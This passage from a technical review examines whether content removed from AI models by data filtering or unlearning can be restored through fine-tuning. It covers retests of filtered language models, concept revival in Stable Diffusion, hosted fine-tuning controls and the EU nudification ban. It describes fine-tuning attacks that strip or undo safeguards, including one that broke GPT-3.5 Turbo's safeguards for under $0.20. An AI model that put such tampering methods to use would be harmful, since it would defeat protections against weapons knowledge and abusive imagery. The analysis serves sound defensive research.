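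The experiments were also limited to small, text-only models with no training as chat assistants, and they measured dangerous knowledge only with a quiz. O'Brien and colleagues add that several large developers mention filtering their training data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

### The 2026 retest

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues attacked two of the published models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. Their attack was shorter and more direct. They trained on the benchmark's own questions and answers for 293 updates and set aside 100 questions to test the result. They ran each version of the attack three times, with the examples in a different order each time.

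Before some of the attacks, researchers changed the model's parameters in a way that keeps all its outputs the same and needs little compute and no data or training. One version speeds up the attack and another slows it down.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
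| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The filtered model looks more resistant without the change, but with it, the model learns the training questions as well as the unfiltered one does. The last row weakens the case for filtering just as much, because Rosati and colleagues made the unfiltered model slower to attack than the filtered one without removing anything from its training data. They conclude that this kind of pretraining may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one accounts for how the parameters are arranged.

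The retest shows that a gap in attack speed can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the weights only as released, so some of the resistance they measured may have come from how the parameters were arranged, which an attacker can change.

But the data don't fully support the conclusion. The match at 69% is on questions the model had just trained on, which it could have memorised. On held-out questions, the change reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. With 100 held-out questions, the sampling error on the gap is roughly 7 points, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce it because all three used the same questions. The remaining gap could be zero or twice as large.

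The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the attack on the filtered model but not the attack on the unfiltered one. If the same change also made the unfiltered model learn faster, the filter's advantage would reappear. They also did not repeat the long attack with scientific papers. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful. They limit the finding to "these runs and budget" and say that their theorem, which rules out guarantees based only on removed information, does not make filtering useless.

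Another comparison is worse for filtering. Before any attack, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full benchmark, and their strongly filtered model scored 39.9%. After 293 updates, the sped-up filtered model scored 54.0% on the held-out questions, about what it would have scored without filtering. Some of that gain may come from test technique, because the retest kept the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Catching up with the unfiltered model on those questions alone would have raised the filtered model's overall score by almost 8 points.

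### Image models

There is less evidence on images. Pham and colleagues recovered erased concepts by searching for an artificial word, and they needed to know whether such a search could also produce something the model had never learned. If it could, even filtering the training data might not prevent harmful pictures, and recovering a concept from an edited model would not show that the model had retained it.

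Pham and colleagues tried four film characters on Stable Diffusion. They searched a large collection of training images and found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales, few if any pictures of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. The artificial words worked much worse for the two rare characters. They also trained two small models of handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros, and had less success getting that one to produce a zero. They give sample pictures for both tests but no scores.

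These tests kept the weights frozen, so they support only half of the argument. They suggest that a model that saw little of a concept in training has little of it to bring back. They don't measure how hard it is to teach the concept by fine-tuning, which can be easy for images. In Zheng and Yeh's tests of IMMA, some attackers taught an undefended model what a particular chair looks like. A character or face filtered out of the training data would presumably be no harder to teach.

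Filtering images is also difficult, as the flagged images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed. Pham and colleagues cite a study that found many offensive images in a widely used training set even after standard filtering. And developers have to choose what to filter before training starts, so filtering doesn't help an artist who objects after the model is released.

### Content the model can work out

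Even a perfect filter removes only documents, and a model may still be able to produce the same content from the documents that remain. Alkhatib and colleagues raise this as a general objection to using retraining as the standard for unlearning, since a model's abilities can extend to material it never saw. Their SpongeBob pictures may be an example, but the test cannot show whether the model assembled the character from other cartoons or learned him from pictures that got into the openly licensed training data.

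In the Gaussian example from the first section, the refitted model still put about 4% of its mass on the target set because it extrapolated from the permitted samples. If the learner instead deletes every sample at least 1 away from zero, that mass falls to about 0.5%. But the learner then discards 32% of the data instead of 13%, and more than half of the deleted samples are harmless. The model also produces harmless values between 1 and 1.5 in absolute value less than half as often as it did with the narrower filter.

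A reader made the same objection about language models in the LessWrong thread where O'Brien posts about his work. The reader argued that a model with no explicit knowledge of a weapon might work out how to make one from general physics and chemistry, and that the only way to prevent this would be to remove the general science or weaken the model's reasoning. The reader conceded that language models had been bad at this kind of invention so far, but doubted that this would last. O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" and then fail as models become more capable. *Deep Ignorance* does not settle the matter, because it tested recall of facts in small models.

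General knowledge also reduces the training an attacker needs. In a separate experiment, Rosati and colleagues took a very small language model that had only general pretraining and taught it to tell world news from business news in about 75 updates. A copy that had learned the task and then unlearned it needed about 252 updates, and a model with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. So the model with no specific training on the task was easier to attack than the unlearned one. The task is easy, and the original pretraining may have included news, but the result shows that $C_{\mathcal{X}}$ can be small even when the model was never specifically trained on the task.

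Never training on the content protects it best when the model can't infer it from other data. If seven digits of a private phone number are unknown, a model that never saw the number has a one in ten million chance of guessing them. An attacker must already have the number to teach it to the model, so they gain nothing from the attack. But a model that has learned to paint in general may need only a few examples of a painter's style to produce pictures in that style that the attacker did not already have.

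## The case for keeping control of the weights

The impossibility argument assumes that the attacker chooses every update. A provider that keeps the weights can make that assumption false and still let customers adapt the model. In *fine-tuning as a service*, a customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's servers. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence for such services, points out that this arrangement makes the provider fully responsible for safety and may expose it to legal liability.

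### What changes when the provider runs the training

The overwriting argument no longer applies, because a customer cannot replace the weights. Recovery time also becomes easier to manage. A learner who publishes a model needs a long recovery time against every attack $\mathcal{A}$ that anyone might try. A provider chooses the update rule, the step size and the number of updates $T$, so an attack fails if

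$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) > T$$

for that one procedure. With a defence such as IMMA or TAR, the provider can simulate exactly the training it will later run, so the real attack can differ from the simulated one only in the customer's data.

The provider can also change the loss. In the toy generator from earlier, all outputs lie on a line at height $a$, the learner has set $a = 0$, and the target disc covers heights from 4 to 6. Suppose an attacker submits examples with an average height of 5, and the provider mixes in its own examples at height 0 with weight $\lambda$. Training then minimises

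$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 5)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}a^2,$$

which gives $a = 5/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the line stops at 3.33 and misses the disc. But examples with an average height of 7.5 would bring it to exactly 5, and none of them needs to lie in the disc, so a search of the data for unwanted content would find nothing.

A fixed limit works better here. If the provider never lets $a$ exceed 3.5, no dataset can move the line into the disc. An honest customer who wants a height of 3 still gets it, while the mixed-in examples would have left them at 2.

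Large networks have no such limit. Alkhatib and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x) = abx$ with weights $a$ and $b$. Changing $b$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $|a\delta x|$, which can be very large if $a$ is large. A provider who restricts how far the weights move therefore still has to test the outputs. The kind of certificate Alkhatib and colleagues propose suits a hosted model, since the provider can test again after every training job. However, their main example of a statistical guarantee requires future inputs to resemble the test inputs, and an attacker can choose unusual ones.

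### Controls in use

Microsoft screens training data automatically. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer gets a list of the categories involved. When a job succeeds, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI also tests all fine-tuned models, according to its developer guide *Safety checks*. If its monitoring suggests that a user is breaking the rules, OpenAI may hold back an answer until further checks are complete. It can also block that user's access to a model, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

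Screening the data and testing the model are complementary, because harmless-looking examples can still weaken a model's safeguards. *Surgery* assumes that the harmful examples in a customer's file cannot be separated from the harmless ones, so the provider has to make the training itself safer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) instead gives a language model access to the training data and to the model before and after tuning. The language model queries both versions and rates the risk of the fine-tuning job. An outsider could not make this comparison without the customer's data.

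### How well the controls work

Hosting a model without releasing its weights has not been enough to prevent fine-tuning attacks. In a 2023 study summarised in a Stanford HAI policy brief, researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. That result is too old to show how well today's checks work. Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies they cite also worked through public fine-tuning services.

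Safety tests of fine-tuned models can also be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, varying details such as the random seed, and found that fine-tuning made the models less safe and the safety measurements less consistent. A provider that tests a tuned model once may therefore approve a model that would fail a second test, or reject one that would pass.

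Customers have complained of what look like false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that a model failed after being retrained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. In another thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples in a rejected file. OpenAI may deliberately use different standards for the two checks, since an attacker could use an identical public tool to find out what would pass.

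Some honest customers need data that a screen is designed to catch. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help because its screen had flagged 70 lines of training data as violent. Her organisation needed those lines to build a classifier.

These complaints don't show how common false alarms are, but even an accurate check would produce many if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 jobs are attacks, and a check catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest jobs. It would flag 90 attacks and 999 honest jobs, so about 92% of flagged jobs would be honest.

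A provider must also be willing to use its control. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated large numbers of sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Users did not need to fine-tune anything. She adds that OpenAI and Google block prompts for such images, but that people can get around the blocks.

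Even so, a successful attack on a service gives the attacker less than one on an open model. The restored model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can filter its outputs or delete it, and the attacker cannot publish it for others to download.

### What users lose without open weights

A customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to keep offering it. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, according to an announcement that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. The quoted announcement gives no reason, and the customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. A small firm that had downloaded an open model could keep training and running it.

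Keeping control of the weights also limits researchers' access. Casper and colleagues say open weights allow wider research and make power less concentrated, and they cite independent safety studies that became possible when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Much of the research on restoring removed content also depends on open weights. For example, Rosati and colleagues could retest O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models because the weights were public.

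These drawbacks are easier to justify for some content than for others. Keeping a whole model closed to stop people from imitating one painter would deprive every other user of the weights. The case for keeping it closed is stronger if fine-tuning could restore content that could help someone build a weapon.

### The attacker's other options

An attacker who wants the content doesn't have to get it from any particular model. The cost of obtaining it is at most

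$$\min(C_{\text{service}},\, C_{\text{theft}},\, C_{\text{open}}),$$

where the terms are the costs of getting past the provider's controls, stealing the weights, and restoring the content in the best comparable open model. Improving a service's controls raises only the first. Someone who steals the weights has the same freedom as after an open release.

Open models limit the benefit of keeping weights private, even if the weights are never stolen. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, keeping a model closed delays access to comparable abilities by about a year at most. That delay could still be useful, for example if it gives others time to prepare for a dangerous ability. For many unwanted images, keeping a new model closed causes no delay, because adequate models are already public. According to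 sources that Casper and colleagues cite, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A learner who hasn't decided whether to publish a model can release it in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend experimenting with partial access first, so that the learner can watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan, though this helps only until the weights are public.

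### Measures after an open release

Once a model is public, model-hosting platforms can still make restored versions harder to find by banning and removing them. Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards. Most people who want such a model would presumably rather download one than train it themselves. Removing restored models from a platform takes away that easier option, although existing copies remain.

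Licences and acceptable-use policies can prohibit restoration, and they give the learner grounds to act against a company that ignores them. But finding the responsible person can be difficult, since open models often pass between many people in several countries. Casper and colleagues therefore call for better ways to trace where a modified model came from and how people use it.

### The European ban

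The European Union has banned AI systems that generate certain intimate or abusive material since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. The ban is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act that entered into force on 27 July, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendment's text. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigation. It does not cover an artist's style or an ordinary imitation of a celebrity's voice.

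The ban binds different parties under different conditions:

| Party | When the ban applies |
| --- | --- |
| Provider of a system intended to make the banned material | Whenever it puts the system on the market or into service |
| Provider of any other system | If the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the safeguards are inadequate |
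| Deployer, such as a business using the system | If it uses the system in order to make the material |

According to Köver, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system. An attacker who restores banned content and publishes the model would then be a provider. The law is less clear about someone who only uses a restored model at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still apply to them.

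The original learner's duties depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the new article does not define. If any fine-tuning counts as significant, a learner whose model does not produce the removed content when prompted has met the standard, however easily someone could restore that content. If a short, simple attack does not count as significant, the learner may need a defence that survives one. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

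Under the introductory recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even after foreseeable attempts to get around them. A filter that users can switch off would probably be hard to defend as the only safeguard. Once misuse comes to light, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. A provider that hosts its model can be expected to do more, such as following up and reporting misuse.

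AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published before the law was final, warned that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. The organisation wanted the ban to exempt developers who take suitable precautions and act against misuse. Köver reports its concern that liability for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The conditions on providers address much of this concern, although small developers still have to work out what is adequate.

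National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular websites for making such images were still accessible in the EU that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

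## How much data and training restoration takes

Kong and Chaudhuri expected their redaction to hold against an attacker who has too few recordings of a celebrity's voice. Whether it does depends on what the edit left in the weights. If the model can still produce the voice, the attacker may need very few recordings, or none; otherwise, the attacker needs enough to teach the model the voice.

### A retrained model as the control

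A capable model can learn new things quickly, so a quick attack does not prove that the content was still in the weights. A researcher can test whether it was by giving the same fine-tuning to the edited model and to a model retrained without the removed content, which is the usual standard for unlearning, and comparing the results.

Let $S$ be the removed examples that the attacker has. Write $A(\theta, S)$ for the weights that result from fine-tuning $\theta$ on the retained data together with $S$, and $\text{acc}$ for accuracy on the removed examples outside $S$, which the model cannot have memorised during the attack. The quantity of interest is

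$$\text{acc}\big(A(\theta_{\text{edited}}, S)\big) - \text{acc}\big(A(\theta_{\text{retrained}}, S)\big).$$

If it is positive, restoring the content is easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiments are a reason for caution, since two models can also learn at different speeds because of how their parameters are arranged. The evidence for leftover content is strongest when $S$ is empty, because the fine-tuning data then contain none of it.

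Henderson and colleagues compare with random weights, which is a different test because a retrained model keeps its general ability. Attacking the retrained model requires $C_{\mathcal{X}}$ instead of $C_0$.

Comparing the edited model with a retrained one also shows when a shortage of examples protects the learner. Suppose an attacker needs $n_e$ examples to restore the content in the edited model and more, $n_r$, to teach it to the retrained one. The attacker fails against both models with fewer than $n_e$ examples and succeeds against both with $n_r$ or more. With a number in between, the attacker succeeds only against the edited model, and only because the edit left some trace of the content behind.

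### Recovery without any examples

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which $n_e$ was zero. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then used various unlearning methods to remove 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. They chose atypical aeroplanes because a model retrained without the removed pictures would still recognise ordinary ones, leaving nothing to restore.

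After unlearning with three of the methods, the classifiers recognised around 50% of the removed pictures, about as many as the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models for ten passes through the retained pictures alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's hardly changed.

A repeat of the test used 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. This time, adding 100 of the removed pictures to the fine-tuning data did not help the retrained model recognise the other 400, because learning one atypical picture helps little with recognising another. Several of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100% accuracy. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models was smaller but still clear. After fine-tuning without any removed examples, accuracy rose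 from 85.7% to 93.4% for SCRUB, an unlearning method that pushes a model's answers on the removed pictures away from the original answers, and fell from 67.5% to 63.5% for the retrained model.

A common privacy test did not reveal the problem. The test uses a model's loss to predict whether a picture was in the training data. Its accuracy was 51.6% for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, where chance is 50%, so by this measure SCRUB appeared to have worked.

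The attack assumes access to the retained training data. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues instead used new pictures of the same kind, as attackers who cannot get a developer's training data would have to do. These models also only choose between labels, and recovering the right label for a picture the user supplies is easier than generating such a picture.

### Relearning from twenty examples

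Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made a similar comparison with generative models. They used variational autoencoders, which turn a noise vector into a picture. They removed the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits and male faces from a model of celebrity photographs, then fine-tuned each edited model for 50 updates on 20 of the removed pictures. If $p^{(t)}$ is the share of generated pictures that show the removed class after $t$ updates, and $p_r^{(t)}$ is that share for the retrained model, their score is

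$$\frac{|p^{(50)} - p^{(0)}|}{|p_r^{(50)} - p_r^{(0)}|}.$$

For faces, four unlearning methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53, so the edited models recovered faster than the control. For digits, the same methods scored between 0.26 and 0.29. An edit can therefore leave a model harder to teach than one that never saw the content, at least for the first 50 updates. The same was true of Rosati and colleagues' unlearned news classifier.

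The scores are rough because each comes from a single attack, with 128 generated pictures per check. All the edited face models also share one control, so if the control happened to learn slowly in that run, all four scores would be too high. The two results still suggest that no rule about $n_e$ and $n_r$ will hold for every dataset.

### Erased concepts in text-to-image models

Retraining Stable Diffusion without a concept is expensive, so the studies of text-to-image models lack this control. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) partly made up for this by fine-tuning on data without the erased concept. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each model on other concepts of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of different celebrities.

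The table gives the percentage of version 1.4's pictures in which an automatic classifier found the erased content before and after fine-tuning. ESD is Gandikota and colleagues' method. The objects were cars, ships and birds.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD (for images) | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | model ruined |
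| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the most convincing because pictures of other people contain no information about what an erased person looks like. A model that had never seen that person would presumably have stayed near zero. The control matters more for unsafe content, which a model may put together from harmless parts. Most of the methods had also removed little of the unsafe content.

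Restoring erased content took little training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, the model began generating them again within 20 updates on 250 pictures. In some cases, a model even generated the erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

UCE resisted restoration far better than the other methods. It edits only the layers that process the prompt, using a formula instead of training, and maps a name, such as a celebrity's, to a general term like "a person".

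According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), George and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content under every method they examined. They fine-tuned in stages, starting with concepts close to the erased one and moving to more distant ones, and recorded the first stage at which the content came back.

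Aladawi and colleagues used the same procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten checkpoints numbered 0 to 9 and up to 500 pictures. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and the pictures matched the prompt nearly as well as the original model's did. Revival is common, but it depends on the method and the concept. With the version of ESD that edits everything except the prompt-reading layers, golf balls returned at checkpoint 1, after only 50 pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned at checkpoint 6. But four of the seven erasures that initially worked lasted through all ten checkpoints.

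### When the attacker does have examples

UCE resists fine-tuning on unrelated data, but not training aimed at restoring the erased content. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten kinds of object and five painters' styles with ESD and UCE, then attacked the models in two ways. One attack fine-tuned the models on pictures of the erased concept, and the other trained them towards a reversed version of ESD's objective. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten kinds.

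| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | Attack with pictures | Reversed objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Golf balls had largely survived erasure with UCE, at 68.5%, but the attack with pictures reduced them to 15.0%. Liu and Zhang also found that each attack took less than seven minutes on one graphics card, but they timed the attacks only for the cassette player. The classifier recognised it in just 6.75% of the original model's pictures, so there was little ability to restore.

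The attack with pictures could have partly taught the model the objects anew, since the same kind of fine-tuning can teach a model a concept it never had. Running the attack on a control model retrained without the objects would have shown whether it did. The reversed objective avoids this problem only if its training signal comes from the erased model. The paper's notation leaves open whether the signal comes from the original model instead, in which case the attack copies the ability from a model that still has it.

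The results for painters are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on pictures, the ESD models scored an average of 0.67 for similarity to a description of the style, while the original model scored 0.22. Since the attacked models scored three times as high as the original, the score cannot reflect only how much of the lost ability came back. These models may have been copying the examples.

### Why unrelated training can restore a concept

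Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a very simple diffusion model. A noisy picture is $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ says how much of the picture is left. The model estimates the noise as $Wx_t$, where $W$ is a matrix, and fine-tuning minimises the average of $\|Wx_t - \epsilon\|^2$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the fine-tuning pictures, the gradient is

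$$\nabla L = 2\big(W(\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)I) - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,I\big).$$

The erased concept corresponds to a set of directions in picture space, and $P$ is the projection onto them. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume perfect erasure, meaning $PW = 0$. They prove that the gradient's component in the concept's directions then has size at least $2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how much those directions overlap with the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

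The bound is correct, but it does not support this explanation. Putting $PW = 0$ into the gradient gives

$$P\,\nabla L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P,$$

which does not contain $\gamma$ at all. The gradient is just as large without any overlap, because noise has a component in every direction and the model has to learn to remove it. It is also the same for an untrained model with $W = 0$.

A single direction makes the difficulty clearer. If the fine-tuning pictures have variance $\lambda$ along it, the best weight is

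$$w = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha\lambda + 1 - \alpha},$$

and the model's estimate of the clean picture is $x_t$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\lambda/(\alpha\lambda + 1 - \alpha)$. Take $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight moves from 0 to 0.71 and the model keeps 71% of $x_t$. With $\lambda = 0$, the weight moves twice as far, to 1.41, but the model keeps nothing. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat large updates in low-variance directions as a sign that the concept is coming back. In this example, the largest update teaches the model to remove everything in the concept's direction as noise. (Their lower bound on the size of the update is also twice the true value when $\lambda = 1$ and the overlap is complete.)

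A model with shared weights explains the experiments better. Suppose a model draws person $i$ with strength $g u_i$, where $g$ is a weight that all faces share, $u_i$ belongs to one person, and a strength of 1 is a good likeness. At first $g = u_A = u_B = 1$. The learner tries to remove B crudely, by lowering $g$ to 0.2. Someone then fine-tunes the model on pictures of A alone, minimising $(g u_A - 1)^2$. With small steps, gradient descent keeps $g^2 - u_A^2$ constant, so training ends at $g \approx 0.79$ and $u_A \approx 1.26$. The strength of B has risen from 0.2 to 0.79, although the fine-tuning used no pictures of B. In a model never trained on B, $u_B$ is 0, so the strength of B stays at 0.

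If the learner instead sets $u_B$ to 0 and leaves $g$ unchanged, training on A does not restore B. An attacker with pictures of B can still raise $u_B$ quickly, because $g$ is intact. This matches the results for UCE, which resisted unrelated fine-tuning in one study but failed to resist targeted fine-tuning in another. Real networks do not separate shared weights from content-specific ones so neatly, but the example shows how an edit can prevent accidental restoration and still be easy for an attacker to reverse.

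### The celebrity's voice

Kong and Chaudhuri's speech model was never trained on the five voices they redacted. Retraining it without those voices would therefore give back the original model, which could already produce them, so even a perfect match with the retrained model would offer no protection.

Their redaction changed only the conditioning network, so an attacker without recordings of the celebrity could try fine-tuning on other people's voices, hoping the network would go back to treating all voices alike. None of these studies tested this on speech, and it could fail, as unrelated fine-tuning mostly did against UCE. But the image experiments are reason enough not to assume that an attacker needs the celebrity's recordings to undo the edit.

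A shortage of recordings would protect the celebrity if the model had lost the ability to produce that voice and could not work it out from other voices. The same conditions held for the atypical aeroplanes in the retrained classifier and for the filtered knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, which training on Wikipedia text did not bring back. But a speech model that generalises well to new speakers can work out the celebrity's voice from other voices, and that ability to generalise is what makes it useful.

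### Moving the weights further

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted fairly well which unlearned models would recover. SCRUB and the other methods that failed had barely moved the weights. Mixtures of the original and SCRUB weights also performed well at every ratio, whereas mixtures of the original and retrained weights performed badly.

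They therefore tried to move the weights away from their original values. Their simplest method, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures to repair the damage. Another, Weight Dist Reg, trains on the retained pictures while rewarding distance from the original weights. After Weight Distortion with a single pass through the retained pictures, the attack raised accuracy on the removed aeroplanes only from 43.5% to 61.1%. After one pass of an older method, which just continues training on the retained pictures while shrinking the weights, the same attack brought accuracy to 99.99%.

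The older method eventually became fairly resistant, with 66.1% after 100 passes. But those passes took about 2.5 hours, and training the original model took only 3, so unlearning saved little time over retraining.

Weight Distortion reduces accuracy somewhat. After the attack, the model classified 90.1% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 93.7% for the older method after one pass. In these tests, the most resistant models were generally the least accurate, and TAR added no resistance.

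Distance from the original weights cannot protect a model by itself. Networks like these rescale their activations after most layers, so one could multiply many of the weights by ten without changing any output. The weights would then be far from the original ones, but the removed pictures would be no more forgotten. Noise presumably works because it destroys information that training on the retained pictures does not restore. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes the idea further and repeatedly mixes the weights with random ones. After enough rounds, the result resembles an untrained network, and restoring the removed pictures requires most of the original training.

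These defences also fail when the original weights are public. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing the original and edited weights can even reveal which concepts the publisher wanted to hide.

### Projecting the gradient

Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) is a defence for text-to-image models that have already had a concept erased. The learner picks harmless concepts that look similar to the erased one and records what each layer of the network receives as input while it draws them. For each layer, the method finds the main directions of those inputs and builds a projection $P$ onto them. It then trains the model for another 100 updates, replacing each layer's gradient $G$ with

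$$G\,(I - P).$$

If an input $r$ lies in the main directions, then $Pr = r$ and the update leaves the layer's output for $r$ unchanged. The learner can therefore strengthen the erasure without disturbing similar concepts.

The algebra restricts only the learner's own 100 updates. Aladawi and colleagues claim that this "ensures that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure", but the algebra doesn't show that, because someone who fine-tunes the released model later uses the ordinary gradient. Any protection has to come from where those 100 updates leave the weights, which experiments have to test.

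PGU was tested on models erased with the more vulnerable version of ESD and compared with Meta-Unlearning. Meta-Unlearning simulates attacks during training and makes related harmless concepts break down if the model relearns the erased one.

| | No defence | PGU | Meta-Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh: first revival | Checkpoint 6 | None | Checkpoint 7 |
| Van Gogh: highest recognition rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
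| Golf ball: first revival | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 4 | None |
| Golf ball: highest recognition rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Time to apply | – | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

PGU takes little compute and clearly helped, but its full success with Van Gogh depends on the 30% threshold, since the style came within 1.4 points of counting as revived. The result also depends on settings chosen in advance. Keeping fewer or more of the main directions let Van Gogh return at checkpoint 8. For golf balls, using eggs, pearls and marbles as the similar concepts delayed revival to checkpoint 4, while other sports balls delayed it only to checkpoint 2. With the version of ESD that edits only the prompt-reading layers, golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 with or without PGU.

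The experiments covered two concepts and used at most 500 fine-tuning images. That is a reasonable test for a developer worried about customers reviving a concept by accident, but it is less informative about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep training after the last checkpoint.

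## Whether measured resistance survives a longer or different attack

The learner commits to a defence before release and the attacker chooses the training afterwards, so a defence that withstood one fixed attack in testing may still fail under a longer one. The learner can run a longer test, but the attacker can train for longer still. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

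### Repeating the tests of TAR and RepNoise

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how much a verdict can depend on details of the test. They took published language models with two defences, TAR and RepNoise, and repeated the makers' own attacks with small changes. (RepNoise is the defence from *Representation Noising*, which makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise.)

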